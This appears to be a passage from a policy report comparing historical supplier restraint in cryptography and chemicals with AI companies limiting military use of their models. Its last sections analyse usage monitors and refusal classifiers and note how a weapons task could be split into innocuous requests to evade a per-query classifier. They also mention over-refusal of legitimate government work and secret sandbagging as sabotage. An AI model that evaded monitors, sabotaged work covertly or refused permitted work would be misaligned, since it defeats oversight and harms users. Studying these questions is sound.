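Foreign suppliers were filling the gap that American companies had left. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. The count came from searches of the web and trade publications and from requests on specialist mailing lists. At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than DES. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. In all, 512 foreign companies made or distributed encryption products, which were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

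An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the research, and its list of products does not show how many people bought them. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in 1996 had found that American software still dominated world markets. But American companies did lose business. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that barely existed in the mid-1990s. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in 10% or less of Brokat's revenue, so the export rules had also cost American companies sales of much more than encryption. According to the same committee, foreign customers were often told that all American encryption came with a back door, which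 was close to the truth for the exported version of Notes.

Courts also ruled against the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over the requirement to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the export regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Judge Fletcher wrote that they gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

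The court soon withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. The government then changed the regulations, and on 11 April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the litigation ended in 2003 without restoring the 1999 ruling.

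The new regulations, announced in September 1999, took effect on 14 January 2000 and allowed most commercial customers to buy strong American encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the remaining controls: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

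It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. Congress was also considering bills to relax the controls, including the PROTECT Act, which a Senate committee approved in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Perhaps the most telling change was that the NSA came to support looser controls in the late 1990s, as *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes. The NSA had been the agency that most wanted the restraint, and little else kept it in place once the NSA stopped insisting on it.

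### Apple's refusals

Apple did roughly the opposite of Lotus. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered it to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, two months earlier. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system without this protection, so that a computer could try every passcode. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, so the search would have been easy.

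Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other iPhones, that the All Writs Act of 1789, which the government invoked, did not authorise such an order, and that forcing the company to write code was compelled speech. In March the Justice Department told the judge that an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone, and dropped the case, so the courts never settled the matter. Apple's refusal delayed the government by some weeks and avoided a precedent that could have applied to every other phone maker.

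In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that customers around the world kept in iCloud. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple does not hold the keys to most of a customer's stored data and so cannot hand over the contents. Apple did not build a way in. On 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It later challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

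In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door that would have exposed Americans' data. But in September the British government reportedly issued a second order, limited to British users.

Apple kept its promise not to build a back door, but British customers who could no longer use the setting still lost its protection. Apple holds the keys to their iCloud backups and can be required to produce the contents. Apple's refusal therefore gave a government that wanted its own citizens' data much of the access it sought, though not access to everyone else's data.

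### Which lessons carry over to AI

Most restraint in cryptography kept a technology away from foreigners and criminals at the state's request, whereas Anthropic's restrictions limited what the state itself could do with a technology. Others in the market therefore face different incentives. A cryptographer who ignored the NSA in 1980 risked a secrecy order or the loss of a grant, while an AI company that ignores Anthropic's example may win a contract. A limit that the government opposes will probably not last as long as one it supports, and even paper review, which the government supported, lasted only about a decade.

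The number of suppliers mattered in both cases. Review worked fairly well while a few dozen people, most of whom knew one another, produced nearly all the research. It broke down when the field grew, as would be expected, since more suppliers make it easier to replace any who hold back. The developers of the most capable AI models are also few, but they have not behaved like Wallerstein's cryptographers, who mostly cooperated.

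Xerox's decision not to publish Merkle's paper became irrelevant as soon as one copy reached thousands of computers, and open-weight models could make an AI company's refusal irrelevant in the same way. The Hoffman survey suggests that foreign suppliers can also undermine restraint. However, the Pentagon is unlikely to buy a model for autonomous weapons from a Chinese company, whereas a bank in Frankfurt was happy to buy from Brokat. Foreign competition may therefore undermine an AI company's refusal less than it undermined export controls, and the refusal's effect depends mainly on the Pentagon's domestic alternatives.

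Inman's remark about demand does not apply to AI, because armed forces already want it. Strong encryption spread slowly because few people wanted it, which made restraint look more effective than it was.

Apple's cases are the closest parallel because Apple was also refusing its own government or a friendly one. It could refuse in 2016 because the FBI needed it to create new software, and an iPhone accepts only operating-system software that Apple has signed. An AI developer is in a similar position when a ministry asks it to train a model that rarely refuses. Its position is much weaker after delivery, when the model runs on the ministry's systems and only a contract forbids the uses it objects to. Apple's refusal was also good for business, because hundreds of millions of its customers wanted the security it was protecting. Few of Anthropic's commercial customers have any direct stake in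 whether the Pentagon uses Claude in an autonomous weapon, though some may prefer a supplier that refuses.

The relaxation of 2000 kept one kind of limit, the licence review for foreign governments and armed forces. Like a usage policy, it depended on who the customer was and left the technology on general sale. But government officials enforced it, and it applied to every American exporter.

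## Supplier restraint in dual-use chemistry

In 1990 two American chemical companies refused to sell the US Army thionyl chloride to make nerve gas. Manufacturers ordinarily use the chemical in pesticides and plastics. This is the closest historical parallel to Anthropic's refusal, because the sale would have been legal and the companies were refusing to help their own government make a weapon.

### The thionyl chloride refusal

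The United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987 after an 18-year halt. The Army's new artillery shells were "binary": each carried two less dangerous chemicals that became a nerve agent only when they mixed in flight. To make them, the Army used thionyl chloride left over from the 1950s. This ran out in January 1990, and chemical production at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, stopped. According to Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990), the Pentagon had until 2 June to find 160,000 pounds (about 73 tonnes) of the chemical or risk losing the programme's funding. That funding was the $47 million Congress had provided for that year's shells, according to *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

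Occidental Chemical of Dallas and Mobay of Pittsburgh, a subsidiary of the German company Bayer, were the only American companies that made thionyl chloride in such quantities. Both said their policies barred sales that would contribute to chemical weapons. Mobay's spokesman, Gerd Wilcke, told Time that it was "not ethical to get involved in things that could end up" in such weapons.

On 27 March 1990 the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering forcing the companies to sell (Roanoke Times, *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales*, 1990). It would have used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders. A Pentagon spokesman said the Army was also looking for other sources. He said that some existed, but would not name them or say whether they could deliver. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against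 Anthropic in February 2026 (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

The US government apparently never tried to buy thionyl chloride abroad. Doing so would have been embarrassing, because it had recently pressed a German and an Indian firm to abandon a sale of 257 tons of the chemical to Iran. In late 1989 the Commerce Department had also restricted exports of precursors, the chemicals used to make a weapon's agent, to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Dante Fascell, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Newsweek that preparing to produce chemical weapons while campaigning against them "puts us in a tough position with other countries".

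The companies had reasons besides ethics. German prosecutors were investigating Bayer over sales to Iran of equipment that could help make chemical weapons, and Newsweek suggested that this made Mobay especially wary. HuffPost's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?* summarises a study by the political scientist Karen Winzoski, who traces the industry's reluctance to the Vietnam War. Seven makers of the herbicide Agent Orange had agreed in 1984 to pay $180 million to veterans and their survivors, and the government had refused to share the cost. The binary programme also offered little money in return for the bad publicity. Winzoski puts the latest offer at $124.5 million, much of it for state-run plants, when the American chemical industry was worth $295 billion a year.

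Other companies had refused before Mobay and Occidental did. In December 1981 the Army had invited bids to produce chemicals for sarin, a nerve agent, and the Pentagon had asked large chemical firms whether they would make a component of another agent, VX. All of them said no. The Pentagon then got money to make the ingredients itself at Pine Bluff, so these refusals delayed the programme and made it more expensive but did not stop it. The Pentagon still had to buy basic industrial chemicals, so a second refusal could hurt the programme more than the first.

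### Refusal or agreement?

On 1 June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut each country's stocks to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. In July Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew a request for about $140 million for new binary weapons and prepared to mothball the production lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. The government never forced Mobay or Occidental to sell.

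Winzoski argues that the suppliers' refusal produced the agreement. In the autumn of 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed that both countries stop production immediately, and Bush declined. Bush changed his position in May 1990, after the Army had run out of thionyl chloride and both suppliers had refused its orders. She believes he did so out of necessity, though it looked like a concession.

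The sequence of events partly supports her. In April, Newsweek already expected the two presidents to agree on cuts to their stockpiles, so the refusal can't explain those cuts. But the administration was still keeping open the option of developing new chemical weapons. The halt to production came late in the agreement, and a missing ingredient might explain it.

The programme was failing for other reasons too. Before the Army could use the $47 million, Congress required the contractor that made canisters for the shells to show that it could clear its backlog by 1 October 1990, and a new chemical plant at Pine Bluff had to be working. GAO expected the backlog to last until at least January 1991. The plant, due in October 1989, was not finished until the end of August 1990 and still had to pass its tests. The Army therefore could not have met the conditions on time even if Mobay and Occidental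 had delivered in full.

Congress was also losing patience. A Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times that Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the weapons if Cheney had not. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword*, Fascell credited Congress with stopping the weapons and called them militarily useless and unwelcome to America's European allies.

Winzoski's claim that Bush had no alternative seems too strong. Bush could have invoked the Defense Production Act, or he could have waited, since 29,000 tons of chemical agents were already in storage. Winzoski thinks the Pentagon avoided the Act because the companies would have used a court fight to tell the public who wanted the weapons. That is plausible, but the summit came only nine weeks after the Pentagon confirmed it was considering whether to compel the companies, so it may have removed the need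 for a decision before officials had made one.

The refusal kept production stopped for several months, and the agreement then made the stoppage official policy. The refusal probably made the agreement easier to reach, since Bush was giving up production that the Army could not carry out at the time. In September 1990 the Army still had no reliable supply of thionyl chloride. A year later, the agreement was still not in force because the two countries had not settled how to inspect each other, but Cheney had already ended the purchases.

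This is about the best historical example of arms control by a supplier. The companies held out until two governments reached a deal that restrained both sides. But those governments had been negotiating for years and wanted some kind of agreement. A supplier's refusal can help such talks progress, but it is much less clear that it could start them.

### The precursor trade of the 1980s

While the large companies were turning down the Pentagon, smaller ones were supplying Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other until August 1988. The best-documented American case is Alcolac International, a Baltimore company that made thiodiglycol. Printers and textile firms use this chemical in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas.

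Selling thiodiglycol to Iran or Iraq had required a US licence since April 1984. In early 1988 Alcolac applied to export a large consignment and listed Mexico and Argentina as the destinations. The application used an alternative name for the chemical that was not on the government's control list, so Commerce Department staff decided it needed no licence. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) describes how customs agents with intelligence about the shipment stopped about 118 tons in April, replaced the chemical with water and released the containers, which travelled through Singapore and Pakistan to Iran.

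Alcolac's earlier shipments had contained real thiodiglycol. Over the previous 14 months, 635 tons had reached Iran and Iraq, including 541 tons for Iraq. The invoices listed destinations such as Greece, Switzerland and Belgium. An Iranian diplomat in Bonn had arranged the Iranian purchases, according to JTA's 1989 report on the prosecution, *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*.

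Alcolac pleaded guilty in early 1989 to one count of knowingly violating export law. It was fined $438,000, a little over half of the roughly $775,000 that Iran and Iraq had paid for 635 tons of thiodiglycol, enough to make hundreds of tons of mustard gas. Courts also convicted the company's export manager and several brokers.

Suppliers elsewhere were no more careful. US officials accused a West German manufacturer, Imhausen-Chemie, of helping Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Chemical Milestones*, Iran allegedly acquired 60 tons of thionyl chloride in March 1989, a year before the US Army was unable to get the 73 tonnes of thionyl chloride it wanted.

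Supplier restraint worked against the American government because the Army bought in its own name and had to answer to Congress and the press. It failed against governments that were willing to use brokers and false papers. Company limits are therefore most likely to restrain armies that already accept some outside scrutiny, rather than armies in general.

### The Australia Group

A United Nations team confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons in its war with Iran, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits. The CIA later estimated that these weapons caused more than 50,000 Iranian casualties. Individual countries responded by restricting exports of precursors, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. *The Australia Group at 40*, published in Pearls and Irritations, recounts how Australia invited like-minded governments to Brussels in 1985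 to agree on common controls. That meeting led to the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. The group has no charter. It works by consensus, like the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but it chose members who already agreed on the aim.

The Australia Group's early controls relied heavily on companies' voluntary caution. By May 1989 it had identified 50 precursors, and its members had agreed to control exports of nine of them to all destinations. The other 41 were on a "warning list". Some governments required export licences for these, while others only gave the list to their chemical companies and asked them to be careful about whom they sold to. Members did not agree until May 1991 that governments should control exports of all 50 worldwide.

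Even for the compulsory controls, officials counted on exporters to follow the rules and report suspicious orders. In the two years to February 1991, the US Commerce Department approved 294 applications to export precursors, worth about $112 million, and denied none. GAO found that customs officers had carried out almost no spot checks of chemical containers at the docks until mid-1990, partly because few knew how to handle toxic cargo.

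The effect of the controls is hard to judge. The number of countries with confirmed chemical weapons programmes rose from about five in 1984 to more than 20 in 1991. The controls may have slowed some of these programmes, and several probably began before the controls were complete. But export licences alone clearly did not stop chemical weapons from spreading, and the group's members were meanwhile trying to negotiate a worldwide ban.

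### The Canberra conference

Negotiations on a chemical weapons ban began in Geneva in the early 1970s, and by the late 1980s they were stuck on technical questions. Diplomats had to distinguish chemicals that mattered for weapons from those in everyday industrial use, and find a way to inspect factories that made both. Chemical companies employed the people who knew most about these questions.

In September 1989 Australia brought governments and the chemical industry together at a conference in Canberra. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and those from industry represented about 95% of the world's chemical production. In his *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons*, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke (1989), said that an industry could not "operate in a moral vacuum". He also appealed to the companies' interests, arguing that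 without a convention honest traders would remain under suspicion and might face discrimination, while a ban with credible checks would let them trade freely. Australia had already carried out trial inspections of chemical plants with its own industry.

The companies issued a joint statement that expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and promised to work with governments for a global ban. An Australian delegate called it the first statement the world's chemical industry had ever made on any subject, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Companies had previously disagreed about letting inspectors into their plants, for fear of losing trade secrets. Manufacturers in developing countries had feared that a ban would hold back their economies.

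The nearest equivalent in AI may be the robotics companies' open letter of 2022, whose signatories agreed only to police themselves and their customers. The signatories of the Canberra statement asked governments for a binding treaty and accepted that it would apply to them. Expressing abhorrence of chemical warfare required little of them, but agreeing to inspections was a real commitment.

### Industry's part in the Chemical Weapons Convention

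After the First World War, some American chemical companies lobbied successfully against ratifying the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not join until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, attributes the industry's later support for arms control mainly to public anger over napalm and Agent Orange.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. It did so because its members no longer made such weapons and had nothing to lose, because it preferred to help write the treaty than to receive a bad one, and because it thought opposing a ban would look terrible. In 1987 its board formally committed the industry to working for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies began meeting regularly with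 US officials.

After Canberra, an international group of industry associations also advised the negotiators in Geneva. Its members helped design the procedures for inspecting commercial plants and obtained several protections for confidential information. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, and most of these plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the industry group went further than the governments wanted and proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that could make warfare agents or their precursors. This would have spread the burden more evenly and made it riskier to hide weapons work in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea at first, then worried that inspectors would visit sensitive military sites, and the negotiators adopted a narrower version.

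The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, after more than a century of international efforts to ban chemical weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001). It prohibits their development, production, possession, transfer and use, and requires members to destroy any they have. Like the ban on blinding lasers, it depends on purpose. A toxic chemical is illegal unless its owner has a legitimate use for it in the quantity produced, so the ban also covers agents not yet invented.

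Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, AI companies' usage restrictions forbid certain uses of a product but leave it on sale. The Convention also has a way of checking compliance. It sorts chemicals into schedules according to how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. Companies report what they produce each year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the more important plants. According to a summary of the Office of Technology Assessment's account, the stricter rules apply to the chemicals with the fewest civilian uses.

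| Category | Civilian use | Output at which a plant must report | Notice before a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest precursors | Little or none | 100 grams a year | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: possible agents and other key precursors | Low to moderate | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: older agents and other precursors | High | 30 tonnes | 120 hours |
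| Other organic chemicals | High | 30 or 200 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 120 hours |

A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge" inspection of an undeclared site. Each government must pass laws binding companies on its territory. A company like Alcolac would still have to lie on its paperwork, but it would also have to explain its production figures to inspectors.

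The industry kept supporting the treaty when the US Senate debated it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association called it reasonable and estimated that it would affect about 2,000 companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The Federation's *Business backs the CWC* reproduces an appeal to the Senate that cited chemical exports of $60 billion a year. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined it, so American companies would have lost business if the Senate had rejected it.

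The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, and only four UN-recognised states have not ratified it. Winzoski concludes in *The effects of American scientific communities and industry on US chemical & biological weapons policy* that the chemical industry's efforts made a "tremendous contribution" to this success. The industry probably did contribute that much to the inspection rules and the Senate vote. But the Office of Technology Assessment credits the end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of gas with reviving the talks, and the industry had less to do with those events.

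### How well the comparison fits AI

Restraint was easier to achieve in 1990 because there were few suppliers. The Army needed one of two domestic companies to agree, and both refused. In 2026 only Anthropic refused, and its competitors could replace it.

Copying also weakens an AI company's refusal. An army that uses up a tonne of a chemical has to buy another, so the supplier can refuse each new order. The 1950s stock supplied Pine Bluff for a while, but it ran out. A model isn't used up, so once the Pentagon has Claude Gov on its own systems, it can use the model as often as it likes.

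Inspection is much easier in chemistry than in AI because factories are hard to move, chemicals are produced by the tonne, and inspectors can take samples. It is still difficult, since the United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants in the early 1990s, and almost every chemical needed for a weapon also had a legitimate use. But an inspector could compare a plant's output with its sales. To learn what an army does with a language model, an inspector would need to see the requests and answers, which armies keep secret.

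The taboo on chemical weapons was already strong when Mobay and Occidental refused to supply the Army. Most countries had condemned gas since the First World War, and President Bush had called for a worldwide ban, so the companies were only holding the Army to the president's stated principles. Autonomous weapons have no comparable history of condemnation, so the US government could present Anthropic's refusal as a private company overriding public policy.

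The comparison with the chemical industry is most uncertain when it comes to companies' interest in a treaty. Chemical companies had stopped making weapons long before they campaigned against them, whereas several AI companies have recently begun to work for the military. A ban on autonomous weapons would cost these companies possible future sales. It would help Anthropic, because competitors could no longer win contracts by accepting a use that Anthropic refuses. AI companies may also want to avoid the reputation that Agent Orange gave the chemical industry, but no comparable disaster has yet damaged the AI industry as a whole.

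The difference in the taboo probably weakens the analogy most. The taboo gave chemical companies a common reason to refuse, so the number of suppliers hardly mattered. A third American producer could have sold the Army its thionyl chloride, but when the Pentagon approached a larger group of companies in the early 1980s, all the big ones refused. AI developers have no common reason to refuse. If the public came to see autonomous weapons as it sees nerve gas, several companies might refuse together, and the Pentagon would find it harder to replace them.

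The difficulty of inspection matters less for a supplier's refusal than for a treaty that might follow it. Mobay knew without inspectors that it had not shipped anything, but the Chemical Weapons Convention needed them to verify compliance. The chemical industry could help because its engineers knew what happened inside their plants and how to check it without giving away secrets. AI developers know their models equally well, but they cannot see most of the military uses that a treaty would have to verify.

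## Whether a company can enforce its limits on a military

An AI company can check whether a military is following its usage policy only through the access the military agrees to give it, and on a classified network the company may have no access.

To enforce a limit, a company must be able to detect a breach, stop it, and penalize the customer. It can have one of these abilities without the others. A company that hosts a model can disconnect a customer within minutes but may never learn of a breach. If the model runs on the customer's own servers, the company may learn of a breach from news reports and be unable to stop it.

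Companies have five main ways to enforce their limits. They can write the limits into a contract, monitor how customers use a model, train the model to refuse some requests, keep the model in a cloud they control, or withdraw the service. The table shows what each method can do on a classified network.

| Means | See a breach | Stop it | Impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Only if someone reports it | No | Termination, a lawsuit or bad publicity |
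| Usage monitoring | Yes, if the results reach the company | Only if the monitor can block requests | No, but it provides evidence |
| Training the model to refuse | No, unless the company also receives a record of refusals | Yes, if the request itself reveals the forbidden use | Only the loss of the model's help |
| Hosting only in the cloud | Not by itself, but it makes monitoring easier | Yes, by changing or disconnecting the model | Not by itself |
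| Withdrawing service | No | Yes, if the company hosts the model | The expense and delay of changing supplier |

### What Anthropic could see and do

The best evidence about a company's control over a military customer comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers agree to a usage policy.

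Claude Gov has a much weaker form of the real-time safeguards. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic could therefore rely only on its usage policy, which the court found it "incapable of enforcing" by technical means.

Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a deployed model, so it could not detect a breach or stop one. It could refuse to supply the next model, but a customer satisfied with the current one could keep using it. Anthropic could not easily have tightened its limits through a new version either. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The testers would probably have noticed if a new model had begun to refuse targeting work.

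The government first argued that Anthropic had too much control. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of new versions of Claude.

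Anthropic strengthened its case by showing that it could not enforce its own policy. It had an interest in saying so, and much of the technical evidence came from a declaration by its head of public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy. But the Pentagon ran the systems and had a strong reason to contradict him, and it didn't. That makes the finding fairly reliable, although it covers only Anthropic's models as the Pentagon had installed them.

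### Contract terms depend on people who report breaches

A company that relies on a contract term needs somebody to tell it about a breach, and the customer is one possible source. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two remaining limits. Such a rule works only if officers realise that they are about to exceed a limit and are willing to call. An officer who interprets "autonomous warfare" more narrowly than Anthropic does would see no reason to do so.

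Contractors are another source of information about how the military uses a company's model. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. According to the court's order, the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it.

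This incident suggests that a supplier can hear something about military use from the companies between it and the soldiers. But the Pentagon then cited the question as one of its grounds for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask, and so lose one of their few ways of learning about a breach.

A military can also avoid a company's restrictions by getting its models through an intermediary. OpenAI's terms prohibited military use in 2023, but TechRadar reports that, according to several employees, the Pentagon used its models anyway. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and offered it through its Azure cloud, which was not subject to the same policies. If that account is right, OpenAI may have had no breach to act on, because its ban didn't apply to the Pentagon's use through Azure.

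### OpenAI's claim that it can verify compliance

OpenAI presents its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon as a solution to these problems. It criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national-security work, and said its own models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it controls. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect requests or answers. OpenAI employees with security clearances would also be involved. OpenAI says these measures will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross the company's red lines.

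If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has all three abilities. Its classifiers can find a forbidden request, its software can block it, and the company can terminate the contract. The claim is technically plausible, since a classifier can run in a classified data centre as well as in an ordinary one. Anthropic had much less ability to enforce its limits.

The announcement omits details an outsider would need to judge it, including who reads the alerts, whether a cleared employee may describe them to managers without clearances, and what happens if the Pentagon insists on a request that a classifier has blocked. When The Intercept asked for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent only links to earlier statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

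The Intercept later sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained the contracts, which give OpenAI's claim a little support. They include a "System Oversight" section that is blacked out, but its presence shows that the two sides wrote something down on the subject.

A section on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" is also blacked out. In the disputed document, which OpenAI calls a rejected draft, those models were to have "minimal refusal rates". Biddle reports that the government's lawyer promised to release the correct version but could not give a definite date.

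One unredacted clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. These engineers might notice misuse that a classifier would miss. But their job is to help government employees install and use the system, so they would be reporting on the people they work with. The Intercept quotes a related objection from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute. All four companies' contracts call for them to forecast the risks of their own products, which she considers a conflict of interest. She prefers independent assessment. The same concern applies to a company that verifies compliance with its own red lines.

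Amodei was harsher, calling the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was writing about a competitor, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his own company, so his criticism is not neutral evidence. OpenAI maintains that its signed agreement contains the red lines it announced. Until the government releases the oversight section, the claim of verification rests on OpenAI's word.

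Even if OpenAI fully controlled the classifier, rare breaches would be hard to separate from false alarms. Suppose a classified network handles a million requests a day and 100 of them break a limit. A classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would raise about 1,090 alerts a day, of which only 90 would be genuine. If each alert took five minutes to check, OpenAI would need 11 or 12 cleared reviewers working full-time. It could afford that, but the reviewers would also need to know enough about each operation to tell the genuine alerts from the false ones.

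Some breaches would not show up in any single request. Fortune (2026) describes experts' warnings that AI can combine scattered, individually innocuous data, such as a person's location, finances and search history, into a comprehensive picture of that person's life. A classifier that examined one query at a time might find each one harmless. An engineer who wanted help with an autonomous weapon could similarly divide the work, asking one day for a program that recognises vehicles and another day for one that plans a route.

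### Training a model to refuse

A refusal trained into a model still works after delivery, without any connection to the developer. Trained refusals are therefore the only technical means that could restrict a customer like the Pentagon when the model runs where its developer can't monitor it. According to Biddle, the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a soldier using that version would have to get a target list elsewhere, even if the contract allowed the request.

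The limits that Anthropic defended depend on facts the model usually can't check. An officer may ask for a ranked list of radar vehicles, review it and order a strike, or the same list may go straight to a launcher. Only the second case is autonomous warfare, but the request could be identical in both. If the model refused all such requests, it couldn't provide the targeting support that Anthropic permits. Accepting any assurance of human review would mean relying on the customer's honesty.

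Wrongful refusals also cause problems, as the government pointed out repeatedly in the Anthropic case. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. An agency that studies dangerous diseases presumably has to ask questions that would look alarming from most other customers. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

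There might be no time to negotiate a solution during a battle. An air-defence crew that asks how an incoming missile manoeuvres needs an answer at once. If the classifier in the example above blocked requests instead of flagging them, it would turn away about 1,000 legitimate requests a day to stop 90 forbidden ones. If it wrongly blocked one legitimate request in a hundred, it would turn away about 10,000 a day.

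An army therefore has a legitimate reason to want a model that rarely refuses. Khlaaf suspected that "minimal refusal" meant a model with few or no safeguards, and she may well be right. Both explanations can be true, because the change that lets the air-defence crew get its answer may also lead the model to answer requests that the contract prohibits.

A responsible developer has to disclose what its model will refuse. Secretly training a model to do poor work on autonomous weapons, for instance, would be close to the sabotage the Pentagon accused Anthropic of, and it could endanger soldiers who relied on the model for something else. But once the developer discloses the refusals, the customer can test for them and choose another model. Trained refusals therefore work best against individual users whose own organisation also wants the limit.

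### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A company that hosts a service can withdraw it, as Microsoft did in its dispute with the Israeli military. The dispute concerned surveillance, and the services included ordinary data storage as well as AI, but the enforcement problem was much the same.

In early 2025, Microsoft employees and the public were worried about reports that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft examined documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. Its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (May 2025) reported no evidence that the technology had harmed people or that the Defence Ministry had broken the terms of service. The statement also acknowledged that Microsoft could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in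 a government cloud supplied by other companies.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibited such use, and the company asked the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a new review. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

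Microsoft reached this decision without looking at the recordings. Its president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' content in such an investigation. The reviewers searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of The Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources "had information we could not access".

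Although Microsoft hosted the data, its first review missed the problem, partly because it had promised its customers privacy. It needed journalists to tell it what to look for. A defence ministry would presumably want a similar promise from an AI company before sending it military secrets, so even if the company keeps its model in the cloud, where it could detect a breach, it may not have the right to look for one.

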